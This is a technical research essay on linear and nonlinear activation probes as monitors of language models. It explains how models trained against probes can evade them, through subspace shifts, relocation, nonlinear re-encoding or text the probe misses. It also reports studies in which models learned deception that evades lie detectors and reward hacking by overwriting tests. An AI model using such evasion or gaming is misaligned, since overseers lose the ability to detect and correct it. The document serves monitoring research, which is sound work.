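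A linear score can still be useful here if an operator only cares about whether it crosses a threshold. With weights of 1 and 1 and an alarm above 1, the score flags only (1, 1), so it classifies three of the four cases correctly, with 50% recall and no false positives. Logistic regression doesn't choose these weights because its loss also penalizes the low score on (−1, −1), which contains the concept but scores below both cases without it.

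He and colleagues make a related point about ranking. Suppose texts with a concept score 3, −1, −1 and −1, and texts without it all score 0. Both groups average 0, but if you pair each text with the concept with one without it, the text with the concept scores lower in three of every four pairs. So if logistic regression fails on a changed model, another linear score might still work at the threshold an operator would use.

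### Total and usable information

The concept is "gone" in this example if the word means that logistic regression can't detect it, but the activation still has mutual information with the concept. Mutual information measures how much an activation reduces uncertainty about a concept for an observer with unlimited computing power. Without the activation, the chance that the signs match is 50%, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. An ideal observer who sees the activation has no uncertainty left, so the activation carries the full bit.

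Mutual information obeys the data-processing inequality. If T is the concept, R the activation and c any function of it,

I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R))

so computation can lose information but never add any. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, drew an awkward conclusion from this. They assumed that BERT never produces exactly the same vector for two different words in context. In principle, someone could then work back from the vectors to the sentence, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does.

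This argument applies to any network, even an untrained one, that gives different texts different activations. If an ideal observer could infer deception from a text, the information is also in the activations for that text, so "the information is still there" is a very weak claim about a model.

How much information a probe appears to find depends heavily on the probe. Pimentel and colleagues trained nonlinear probes to identify parts of speech in 11 languages, using vectors from BERT and from fastText, a method that gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In theory, BERT's vectors can't contain less information than fastText's. But the probes extracted more from BERT in only five languages, and in Turkish they extracted less, by 4.2% of the total uncertainty about parts of speech. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data, and suggest that researchers study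 how easily a probe can extract information rather than how much the vectors contain. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers one way to measure this.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already built the observer's limits into the definition. They choose a set V of predictors that the observer may use, such as all logistic regressions. The usable information that X gives about Y is the lowest average error those predictors can reach without X, minus the lowest they can reach with it:

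I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

The error on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the right answer. With logarithms to base 2, the results are in bits. For the matching signs, they are:

| Predictors allowed | Error without the activation | Error with it | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One threshold on a linear score | 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
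| One threshold on the product | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The threshold predictors can assign any probability to each side of the threshold. On the linear score, the best choice is 100% above the threshold and 33% below it.

Xu and colleagues compare this to intercepting an opponent's encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, but they are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. Decrypting them greatly increases the usable information without adding any mutual information, so usable information does not obey the data-processing inequality.

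A network layer can do the same thing as decryption. Suppose a feed-forward block computes the absolute value of h₁ + h₂ and writes it to an unused third coordinate. That coordinate is 2 when the signs match and 0 when they differ. A linear probe gets 0 bits before this layer and 1 bit after it. As *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes, a highly nonlinear representation can have high total information and low usable information. A probe's failure to use the information therefore depends on V as well as on the network.

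### What classifiers recover after removal

Fairness researchers have measured this gap while trying to remove attributes such as gender from a network's representations. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a small recurrent network, which processes text one word at a time, to predict the sentiment of tweets. They also trained a second classifier to predict each tweeter's race from the network's internal vector, and penalised the network whenever that classifier succeeded. The race labels were estimates based on location and wording.

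After 50 passes through the data, the second classifier was right 49.0% of the time, no better than chance. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a fresh classifier with the same architecture on the same data, and it reached 56.0%. On tweets not used in the removal, a fresh classifier reached 59.7%, compared with 64.5% without any removal. The training had therefore removed some of the information, but much less than the second classifier's score suggested. Training against five classifiers at once only lowered the fresh classifier's accuracy to 54.8%.

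This experiment is good evidence that a classifier can fall to chance while information remains, but it doesn't show whether that information is linearly encoded. Both classifiers had a hidden layer, so both were nonlinear, and the fresh one had no extra capacity. The remaining information may have moved to directions the first classifier wasn't using, as in a subspace shift.

Fresh classifiers can also overstate how much of a concept remains. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiments on age and gender. On tweets by new authors from the same collection, fresh classifiers reached 53.5% accuracy for age and 53.7% for gender. On texts from other collections, such as hotel reviews, accuracy was between 48% and 53%, except for age on blogs, where it was 55%.

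When no information had been removed, a classifier for age reached 67.9% on tweets by new authors but about 51% or less on the other collections. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the classifiers had mostly learned correlations peculiar to one sample. They didn't retest race, so the original race result on unseen tweets still stands, though those tweets came from the same collection. A fresh probe that recovers a concept from a model that evaded an older probe should therefore be tested on texts from a different source.

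*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) provides a clearer case of information that linear classifiers miss. A kernel lets a linear method use nonlinear combinations of the numbers in a vector without listing every combination. For two numbers, a polynomial kernel of degree 2 covers their squares and their product, so a linear classifier using it could solve the matching-signs example. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for one direction in the space of these combinations that separated male-associated from female-associated words, deleted it, and trained a network to turn the result back into ordinary word vectors.

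After Ravfogel and colleagues erased a concept with a polynomial kernel, a classifier with the same kernel and settings was right 59% of the time on average, while a polynomial classifier with different settings was right 98% of the time. They found the same pattern after each of the seven kinds of erasure they tried, including a linear one and two that mixed several kernels. Linear classifiers scored 54% to 65%, while a network with one hidden layer scored 97%.

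Traces of a concept could survive erasure in the size of the activations along a direction. Suppose that after erasure, one group of words has values of +2 or −2 along some direction and the other has values of +0.5 or −0.5. Both groups average zero, but the absolute value separates them perfectly.

Every classifier in the experiment, including the linear one, was over 99% accurate before the erasure. So the word vectors originally encoded gender linearly, and the nonlinear traces became visible only because the erasure removed that linear signal. The experiment makes it plausible that a concept leaves a nonlinear residue when its linear signal disappears. But nothing in the classification tests relied on that residue to perform a task, and a language model that evades a probe would have to use it.

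### Circles and magnitudes

Ordinary training can produce representations that a single direction doesn't capture. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) plotted Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B activations for days of the week and months along the two directions with the most variance. The days and months formed circles in many layers, but not all. The exact shape is disputed, and *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) revisits it for weekdays in three models.

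A linear probe can still detect concepts that are arranged in a circle. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, a probe that points at Monday outputs 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday. A linear probe can also separate the weekend from the working week, because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours.

A linear probe fails when a concept alternates around the circle of months. The odd-numbered months are evenly spaced, and so are the even-numbered ones, so both groups have their average at the centre. Logistic regression on this circle alone would do no better than chance at telling odd months from even ones, just as with the matching signs.

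A model may convert such a representation before using it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B represents August as a point on a circle. To work out "six months after August", the model adds the numbers with the same base-10 mechanism it uses for ordinary sums, instead of moving around the circle, then converts the answer back into a position on the circle in late layers. The features in this mechanism repeat at regular intervals as a number grows, and earlier work on ordinary numbers found one that repeats every two steps. If the model also uses that feature for months, a linear probe could read from it whether a month's number is odd or even, which it can't do from the circle at the month's own token.

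Networks can also store two pieces of information in one number at different scales. Suppose a and b are each +1 or −1, and the network stores 10a + b, which can be 11, 9, −9 or −11. A linear probe can read a from the sign. No single threshold separates the two values of b, because b is +1 at 11 and −9 but −1 at 9 and −11. Recovering b requires working out a, subtracting 10a, and taking the sign of what remains.

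*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) found magnitude-based codes in recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence. The networks stored the token from each position at a different order of magnitude, rather than in a different direction. The smallest networks used only this solution, while larger ones had linear representations. This difference gives some reason to doubt that a large language model, which has thousands of dimensions available, would learn such a code without pressure to evade a probe.

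### What a nonlinear code would cost the model

To keep the behaviour, a model that hides a concept in a nonlinear form also has to decode it. For the matching signs, decoding is cheap. Two neurons that turn negative inputs into zero are enough:

max(0, h₁ + h₂) + max(0, −h₁ − h₂)

The sum is 2 when the signs match and 0 when they differ. A feed-forward block usually has thousands of neurons, so two are a small fraction of the total.

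Once the two neurons write their decoded output to the residual stream, the concept is linearly represented again, and a new linear probe at that layer could detect it. The nonlinear code hides the concept from linear probes only between the layer that writes it and the layer that decodes it, so probes at several layers have a better chance of detecting it.

A concept can affect a language model's output without ever becoming linear in the activations. The model's last step multiplies the final activation by a matrix to get a logit for each possible token, and earlier work on concept removal had argued that every concept must therefore become linear by then. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) showed that this argument fails when there are more than two options. Suppose four tokens have the directions (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1).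 The activation (1, 1) gives them logits of 2, 0, −2 and 0, so the first token has the highest logit. Likewise, the activation (−1, −1) gives the third token the highest logit. The first or third token has the highest logit exactly when the activation's two coordinates have the same sign. A linear probe can't detect whether the signs match, but the model's output can depend on it because picking the highest of four linear logits is a nonlinear step.

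"Log-linear Guardedness and Its Implications" proves that a choice between two options can't reveal a concept if the concept can't be predicted from the activation by any classifier that gives only two fixed probabilities, one on each side of a threshold. The matching signs example doesn't meet this condition, because a threshold is right three times out of four. A language model also chooses among a whole vocabulary, so a concept could in principle affect the text without ever becoming linear in the residual stream.

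A nonlinear code is also less reliable when activations are noisy. A linear code could use the same two numbers by storing (1, 1) when the concept is present and (−1, −1) when it is absent. If each number has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best decoder for the linear code is wrong 0.2% of the time. The best decoder for the nonlinear code, which stores the concept as whether the two signs match, is wrong 4.4% of the time because a single flipped sign changes the answer. The model could compensate by using larger numbers, but that would make the activations more unusual.

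Every other component that used the linear signal would also have to change, or use the decoded version later. Elazar and Goldberg's results give a rough idea of how much hiding information reduces performance. When they trained the network to hide race, accuracy on sentiment fell from 67.4% to 64.7%, while accuracy at predicting whether a tweet mentioned another user barely changed. But neither task depended on race, whereas a model that evades a probe still needs the concept for its behaviour, so its performance could fall further.

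Moving the concept to another direction also defeats a fixed linear probe and, unlike a nonlinear code, needs no new decoding step. A nonlinear code therefore has a clear advantage only when the operator keeps training new linear probes. This argument is based on how networks compute, and nobody has measured how often training would produce either result.

### Has a language model done this to evade a probe?

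None of the studies cited here has shown a language model adopting a nonlinear code to evade a probe. McGuinness and colleagues found that nonlinear probes lost some recall, but less than a single linear probe did. The smaller loss could mean that part of the concept had moved into a nonlinear form, but there are more ordinary explanations.

The stronger monitors also had higher recall on ordinary activations, which explains part of their advantage. Some of them were attention probes, which weight the tokens differently, so nonlinearity wasn't the only difference. A nonlinear probe can also combine several directions that a linear probe would treat as interchangeable. In the toy network, a probe that raises an alarm when either h₁ or h₂ exceeds 1 would catch the shifted activation (0.5, 2, 0). A new linear probe that reads h₂ would also catch it, and the concept is as linear as before.

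A nonlinear probe may score well because it computes the concept from other features, which the network represents linearly. Suppose that h₁ records whether a reply claims that a program passed its tests, and h₂ records whether it did. The claim is false when the signs of h₁ and h₂ differ. A nonlinear probe could learn to detect false claims from these two numbers, even if the network never compares them and has no representation of a false claim.

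A low score from a nonlinear probe doesn't prove the concept is absent either. An activation with 3,584 numbers has about 6.4 million pairs whose product could carry the concept, not counting pairs of directions that mix several numbers. With few labelled examples, a probe may fit the wrong pair and fail on new texts.

Better evidence would start with one linear probe trained on the original model and another trained on the changed model, using the same amount of data. If the first probe works but the second fails, and a nonlinear probe succeeds on the changed model, the concept has probably lost its linear form at that location. The comparison by McGuinness and colleagues doesn't include a linear probe fitted to the shifted activations.

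The remaining step is to check whether the model uses the nonlinear form. If its behaviour depends on whether the signs match, reversing the sign of h₁ alone should stop the behaviour when the concept is present and start it when the concept is absent. Reversing both signs should leave the behaviour unchanged, even though it moves the activation further.

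## When does a low score reflect changed behaviour or an outdated probe?

Suppose a customer-service chatbot sometimes tells people that their refund is on its way when nobody has approved one, and a deception probe flags these replies. After further training, the probe stops flagging anything. Apart from the mechanisms described so far, there are four possible reasons:

- The chatbot has dropped the behaviour and now says that nobody has approved the refund.
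- It deceives less well. It says that refunds usually take a few days, which misleads fewer people, or its replies are too garbled to mislead anyone.
- It makes the same false claim in text unlike the probe's training data, such as the style of a legal notice when the probe learned from casual conversations.
- It makes the same false claim in the same words, but training on something unrelated, such as a new product catalogue, has changed its representations and left the probe outdated.

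The honest replies don't produce obfuscated activations, because there is nothing to detect. The legal notice does, even if the network's weights haven't changed. The claim missed by an outdated probe does too, although there was no pressure to lower the probe's score. The vague answer, in which the behaviour is weakened, has obfuscated activations if the people who label the replies still count it as deceptive. Otherwise, its low score is correct.

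The labelling rule can determine an experiment's result. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a loophole that let the model overwrite the tests instead of solving the problem. They counted a run as reward hacking if replies that used the loophole outnumbered correct ones, or if the rate of correct answers fell below half the original model's. Without the second rule, a model that had stopped using the loophole but wrote broken programs would have looked like a success.

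Unfamiliar text can make a probe fail even if the model hasn't been trained further. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that deception probes trained only on neutral examples failed after trivial changes of style, but that adding examples in four styles made them work on styles they hadn't seen. The paper's probes also detected that a model was under deceptive instructions, whether or not the deception succeeded. Like the probes that fired on refused requests, they could keep giving high scores after the behaviour had weakened.

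A probe may also have learned the wrong concept from the start. If the model reports the truth in every training example, the labels for what is true and what the model will say are identical, and the probe can learn either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examined deceptive situations in which these labels were always opposite. A probe trained only on truthful situations failed there, but one trained on both truthful and deceptive situations classified every case correctly from the same activations.

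### Running one model's text through another

A transformer computes activations for any text in its input, even if another model wrote it. Researchers can use this to separate changes in the text from changes inside the network:

1. The original model and the changed model answer the same prompts.
2. Judges who don't see the probe's scores pick out the replies that contain the behaviour.
3. Both models process both sets of replies, and the original probe scores the activations with the same threshold throughout.

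Here is an invented set of results, showing the probe's recall:

| | In the original model | In the changed model |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| New text | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Recall fell by 0.90, from 0.95 to 0.05. If we change the text first, recall drops from 0.95 to 0.40, so the text accounts for 0.55 and the model for 0.35. If we change the model first, recall drops from 0.95 to 0.70, so the model accounts for 0.25 and the text for 0.65. The drop due to the text is therefore 0.55 or 0.65, depending on the order, and 0.60 on average.

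The order matters because the two changes together lower the detection rate by more than the sum of their separate effects. The new text alone lowers it by 0.55 and the changed model alone by 0.25, which add up to 0.80. The other 0.10 comes from replies that the probe misses only when both have changed. Suppose a reply scores 3, the alarm level is 1, and each change lowers the score by 1.5. Either change alone leaves the score at 1.5, which still sets off the alarm, but both together bring it to 0. Averaging the two orders divides the drop from such replies equally between the two changes.

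Gupta and Jenner estimate that changed text caused about 70% of the drop in recall in their experiment. They use three of the four cells: original text in the original model, and new text in both models. In the invented table, the same three cells give 61%. Changing the model before the text gives 72%, but calculating that requires the fourth cell, original text in the changed model.

The share due to text doesn't show how the text differed. Without the second step, honest replies count as misses, and the entire share could come from a behaviour that has stopped. Even with proper labels, the share can include the effects of weaker deception, unfamiliar wording and dilution by added tokens. The method also depends on which tokens the probe reads. If it reads only the user's prompt, the reply can't affect the score, so any drop must come from the model.

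Wong and colleagues made a similar comparison using probe scores instead of recall. They ran the same text through the trained model and the original one, and called the difference between the probe's two scores "representation drift". In runs that penalised the model for high probe scores, misses due to text appeared before drift did.

A low score can also be correct while the probe is deteriorating. In one set of runs, Wong and colleagues used a probe trained on examples of the same loophole, and reward hacking stayed suppressed. But the trained models' scores were on average 0.32 lower than the original model's on the same text, on a scale from 0 to 1. This drift appeared in runs with a new random ordering of the training data, but not when they repeated the runs that the probe's examples came from. Checking only the behaviour would have given an operator no reason to suspect the probe.

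### When training with a lie detector leads to honesty

If a developer uses a probe's output to train a model, the model may drop the behaviour or express it in text that the probe misses. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested which of these happens under different conditions. They built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful reply and a deceptive one. A reply counts as deceptive if information earlier in the conversation directly contradicts it. In one example, a chatbot has a log showing that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened.

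The experiment simulates a company that can afford careful checking for only a few replies. Careful reviewers label 5% of the examples, which are used to train a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The probe then screens the other 95%. Flagged replies go to a careful reviewer, and the rest go to cheaper reviewers, who prefer a lie when they don't recognise it as one.

Cundy and Gleave simulated the reviewers with fixed rewards: 2 for a lie that the detector misses, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie that it catches. The probability that a reviewer prefers the truth to a lie with reward r is

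exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(r))

so a missed lie beats the truth 73% of the time. A caught lie should win 12% of the time by this formula, though the paper puts the figure at 5%.

These rewards favour ordinary lies only if the detector is poor. If it catches a share p of them, the average reward for lying is

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

which exceeds the truth's reward of 1 only when p is below one third. A model trained with a detector that catches 60% of lies should therefore become honest, unless it learns to tell lies that the detector misses unusually often.

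They trained models on these preferences with two methods. DPO uses the pairs of replies already in the dataset. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model generates several replies to each prompt, a separate reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. GPT-4o then labelled the trained model's replies as deceptive or not, and its labels matched human labels 91% of the time.

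With GRPO, the models were honest when the detector's recall was high. Once recall fell below roughly 70% to 75%, the share of deceptive replies jumped to more than 85%. With DPO, the share rose gradually as recall fell and stayed below 25% for realistic detectors. Cundy and Gleave think the results differ because GRPO gives the model feedback on its own replies, while DPO uses one fixed pair of replies per prompt.

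They examined the scores of three trained models in more detail:

| Training | Detector's recall | Deceptive replies | Detector's scores on the new replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% | similar to truthful examples |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% | nearly all below the threshold, but many well above truthful examples |
| DPO | 82% | 15% | higher than truthful examples |

The detector would rarely flag replies from either GRPO model, although one lied in 8% of its replies and the other in 93%. Lowering the threshold would catch many of the second model's lies but also cause more false alarms. This would work less well for the DPO model, because its truthful replies also had raised scores.

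Training also penalised the model for moving its token probabilities away from those of a reference model (KL regularisation). When the detector had about 70% recall at a 0.1% false positive rate, deception fell towards zero as this penalty grew. With a weak penalty, about 90% of replies were lies that the detector missed, and the text became formulaic. The penalty mattered much less when the detector had about 90% recall at a 1% false positive rate.

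Cundy and Gleave scored the trained models' replies by running the detector on the original model's activations. The missed lies therefore belong in the cell for new text in the original model, where only the text can lower the score. They also note that the detector relied partly on the wording of a reply. It is unknown whether the trained models' own activations had also shifted.

The detector recall at which GRPO starts producing deceptive models probably depends on the dataset, and the starting model had already been trained for honesty. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend with model size between 1 and 8 billion parameters. A more accurate reward model generally led to more deception at the same recall, so better training methods could make a given detector less adequate. They recommend detectors with a recall above 90%, strong KL regularisation, methods such as DPO, and a separate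 monitor that isn't used in training.

### Probes as training signals

*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) had earlier used a probe to discourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. The probe read the activations of the reward model, which scores replies during training, and the penalty made several open models less sycophantic. Because the reward model reads only the text, a shift in the trained model's own activations can't lower the penalty unless it also changes that text.

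Other researchers have applied the probe to the model being trained and then checked whether new probes still worked. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) used Gemma 3 1B to generate five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments, then used DPO to train the model towards the least toxic reply and away from the most toxic one. A text classifier picked the two replies in one run, a single probe picked them in another, and ten probes picked them in the third. The share of toxic replies started at 23% and fell in all three runs.

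The probes were measured by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random toxic reply above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The held-out probes were trained on the original model's activations and were not used when training the changed model. The retrained probes were trained on the changed model's activations.

| Replies picked by | Toxic replies after training | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of retrained probes |
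|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Surprisingly, the probes did worst after the run that used no probes. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing replies by probe score gives the model an incentive to keep the features that the probe reads. But each row is a single run, and they tested toxicity on only 100 prompts, so 11% and 15% differ by four replies.

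In a second experiment, they trained the model to imitate toxic comments and penalised it directly for a high probe score. The penalty had little effect on behaviour, with 35% of replies toxic compared with 38% without it. The probe that supplied the penalty had an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 in the run without a penalty, but retrained probes reached 0.973. They believe that training lowered the scores but mostly preserved their order, so a new threshold would restore much of the accuracy.

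AUC can stay high despite this kind of failure because it doesn't depend on the threshold. Suppose toxic replies score 3 and 4, harmless ones score 0 and 1, and the threshold is 2. If every score falls by 2.5, the toxic replies score 0.5 and 1.5, and the harmless ones −2.5 and −1.5. The AUC is still 1, but recall at the old threshold drops from 100% to zero. Lowering the threshold to −0.5 fixes the probe without retraining.

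*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compared fixed probes with probes that the researchers updated as the model changed. In two chat models that complied with harmful requests, training against fixed probes produced the desired probe scores but left much of the harmful behaviour, while training against updated probes greatly reduced it.

However, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the models' replies to harmful requests. One model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for a "bomb dish", meaning a very tasty one. Other replies appeared to comply but contained nothing usable, and some were incoherent, particularly those from Mistral 7B. A harmfulness monitor should give all of these replies a low score, though in some cases the model has lost the ability to answer coherently.

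The results for honesty were clearer. On the MASK benchmark, the honesty score of Qwen3-14B rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single updated linear probe and to 0.75 with several. The replies stayed coherent and often challenged a false premise in the request.

New linear probes still worked after this training. Their AUC was 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99 before. These figures come from running the changed model on labelled texts that existed before the training. They are good evidence that the concepts remain linearly encoded, but weaker evidence that a probe would catch any harmful replies the changed model still writes, because those replies may look quite different.

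### How quickly do probes become outdated?

Probes can keep working after a model has been trained extensively. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on text from DeepSeek-R1. The test prompts used the same alarming words in safe and unsafe requests, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. The probes' AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027, although the direction from the average safe activation to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees.

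A linear probe can still work after such a rotation because it keeps most of the separation between the groups. If both groups form round clouds of equal size, a probe keeps cos θ of the separation after a rotation by θ. At 30 degrees that is 87%, which would lower an AUC of 0.93 to only 0.90. On the reasoning models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the formula predicts, perhaps because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probes' scores.

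*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) had similar results for truthfulness in Mistral 7B. On four sets of statements, a probe from the base model was at most 0.16 percentage points less accurate on the chat model than the chat model's own probe, and on one set it was 4.72 points more accurate.

A threshold can become outdated even when the AUC holds up. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. The old threshold led to more false alarms here, but it would lead to more misses if scores shifted the other way.

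*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning made old probes less accurate and that retraining them on the updated model recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training a model to protect private information did the most harm to probes for private information, whereas safety training left probes for refusal comparatively stable. Training that targets a behaviour may therefore make a probe for that behaviour outdated, even if nobody uses the probe as a training signal.

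The most severe decay comes from small models that were still in training. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps, though the information they had read was still in the activations. Dingeto used pairs of activations from before and after this training to fit a map made up of a matrix and a constant vector. The map restored the probes' performance in all nine cases without new labels. Rotation alone corrected only about half of the change in the activations.

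These studies differ in how far training moved the activations. In Tsatsos's measurements, the cosine similarity between a base model's activation and its successor's on the same prompt was 0.79 to 0.96 for the reasoning models. It was at least 0.9998 for models whose only further training was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own replies. Drift therefore seems less likely after reinforcement learning, but these figures come from a preliminary run on particular models, so they can't replace a measurement in the experiment at hand.

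### Why a control model is needed

If recall falls on text that hasn't changed, the cause must lie inside the network, but it could be either training against the probe or ordinary training. To separate the two, researchers need a control model, which is a second copy of the original trained on the same data and task for the same number of steps, but without a training signal from the probe.

In the invented table, recall on the original text fell from 0.95 to 0.70 in the changed model. If the control model's recall on the same text is 0.74, then 0.21 of the 0.25 drop occurs even without pressure on the probe's score, so that pressure can explain at most about 0.04. If the control's recall is 0.94, ordinary training explains only 0.01 of the drop. The changed model's recall is the same in both cases, so we can't distinguish them from that number alone.

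Wehner and Fritz's run with the text classifier is a control of this kind. Retrained probes had an AUC of 0.926 after the run with one probe and 0.770 after the control run, so it is doubtful that training against a probe caused the 0.074 shortfall from a perfect score in the first run. The two models aren't perfectly matched, because the control model also ended up slightly less toxic, and its remaining toxic replies may have been milder and harder to detect. Ideally, both models should show the behaviour equally often and equally strongly.

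In some runs, Wong and colleagues used the probe to remove flagged replies from the training data instead of lowering their reward. Those models' representations didn't drift, though some models still learned to exploit the loophole. This suggests that the reward penalty caused the drift in the other runs, since reinforcement learning on the same task didn't cause it without the penalty.

They also penalised models with a simulated monitor, which took the correct labels and flipped a random share of them. Neither the wording of a reply nor its activations could make this monitor more likely to err. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed reward hacking at least as well as real probes and text-based monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. The real monitors' initial error rate therefore can't fully explain their failures, and it also mattered that their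 errors followed a pattern.

Training runs differ by chance, so one control run may not be enough. Wong and colleagues trained ten models in each condition and found an average drift of −0.24 (95% confidence interval −0.37 to −0.12) for probes trained on data from other tasks. The gap between 0.770 and 0.926 in Wehner and Fritz's experiment comes from one run of each kind, and they describe their results as noisy.

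## How can one tell the mechanisms apart?

A low score by itself is consistent with all the mechanisms described so far. Researchers can narrow the list with six tests, whose order matters because later tests rely on earlier ones. For example, measuring a fresh probe's recall requires knowing which replies still contain the behaviour.

1. Confirm the behaviour. Judges who can't see the probe's scores label the new replies.
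2. Swap the texts. The original and changed models each process the other's replies, as in the earlier two-by-two comparison.
3. Train a fresh linear probe on the changed model, at the layer and tokens that the old probe reads.
4. Train fresh linear probes at other layers and tokens, on both models.
5. Train nonlinear probes at the old probe's layer and tokens, with controls for what a probe can learn by itself.
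6. Edit the signal that a fresh probe has recovered, and see whether the behaviour changes.

The table lists the results we would expect from each cause. "High" and "low" describe recall on replies that contain the behaviour. No single column distinguishes two rows that share a letter.

| Cause | 1. Behaviour | 2. Old probe on old text, changed model | 3. Fresh linear probe, same place | 4. Fresh linear probes elsewhere | 5. Nonlinear probe, same place | 6. Editing the recovered signal |
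|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace shift (A) | continues | low | high | high | high | changes the behaviour |
| Outdated probe (A) | continues | low | high | high | high | changes the behaviour |
| Relocation (B) | continues | low | low | higher than before at the new place | usually low | changes the behaviour at the new place |
| Nonlinear re-encoding (B) | continues | low | low | high wherever the network has decoded the concept | high, given enough examples | changes the behaviour if the edit fits the code |
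| Same behaviour in different text | continues | high | high | high | high | changes the behaviour |
| Behaviour dropped | stops | high or low | no cases to detect | no cases to detect | no cases to detect | no cases to edit |

The two rows marked A are identical because the activations can be the same whether the mechanism is a subspace shift or an outdated probe. Telling the two apart requires a control model, as in the previous section.

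The mechanisms in the rows marked B are easy to confuse in practice. If a linear probe fails at layer 20 and works at layer 30, the concept may have moved to layer 30, or layer 20 may hold it in a nonlinear code that a later layer decodes. A nonlinear probe at layer 20 can help show which, but it may succeed by computing the concept itself from other features, or fail because it has too few examples. Researchers therefore need the controls and the edits as well.

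Sometimes the behaviour continues but every newly trained probe fails. The model may still represent the concept in a form the probes couldn't learn, or it may have stopped representing it. For example, a chatbot could learn to answer every refund question with "your refund is on its way" without representing whether anyone has approved the refund. A probe would then have no approval signal to find, and only checking the facts would catch a false claim.

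The second column also applies only if the activations shift on all texts. If they shift only under certain conditions, the old probe will still work on old text when those conditions are absent, so the test has to reproduce the conditions in which the probe failed.

### How training data decide a fresh probe's verdict

Suppose the toy network now produces the activation (2, 1, 0) when it deceives on ordinary texts, (0, 2, 0) when it deceives while evading the old probe, and (0, 0, 0) when it replies honestly. The deceptive behaviour occurs when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.5, as it does in both deceptive cases. A researcher trains a new probe whose direction is the difference between the average deceptive and honest activations, with a threshold halfway between the two averages.

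If the probe's training data contain only ordinary texts, its direction is (2, 1, 0) and its threshold is 2.5. The evading activation scores 2, so the probe misses it. If 20% of the deceptive examples are evading ones, the direction is (1.6, 1.2, 0) and the threshold is 2. The evading activation now scores 2.4, and the probe catches it. The network is the same in both cases, but the researcher might conclude from the first probe that the concept has lost its linear form, and from the second that it has shifted within a subspace.

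The number of evading examples a probe needs depends on the training method. With 5% evading examples, this probe would still miss the evading activation, scoring it 2.1 against a threshold of 2.36. Logistic regression can work with fewer because misclassified examples and those near the decision boundary influence it most.

In *Neural Chameleons*, new probes trained only on ordinary activations still failed to detect the evading ones. In *RL-Obfuscation*, detection recovered when evading examples made up about 5% of a new probe's training data. These results are compatible because only the *RL-Obfuscation* probe was trained on evading examples.

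However, a probe trained on evading examples may learn to detect something else those examples share instead of the concept. Suppose the examples are all deceptive and all share a format, which sets h₃ to 1 in the toy network. A probe that reads h₃ would flag every one, but it would also flag an honest reply in the same format. The training data therefore need honest replies produced under the same conditions, and the test data need evading replies from a different source.

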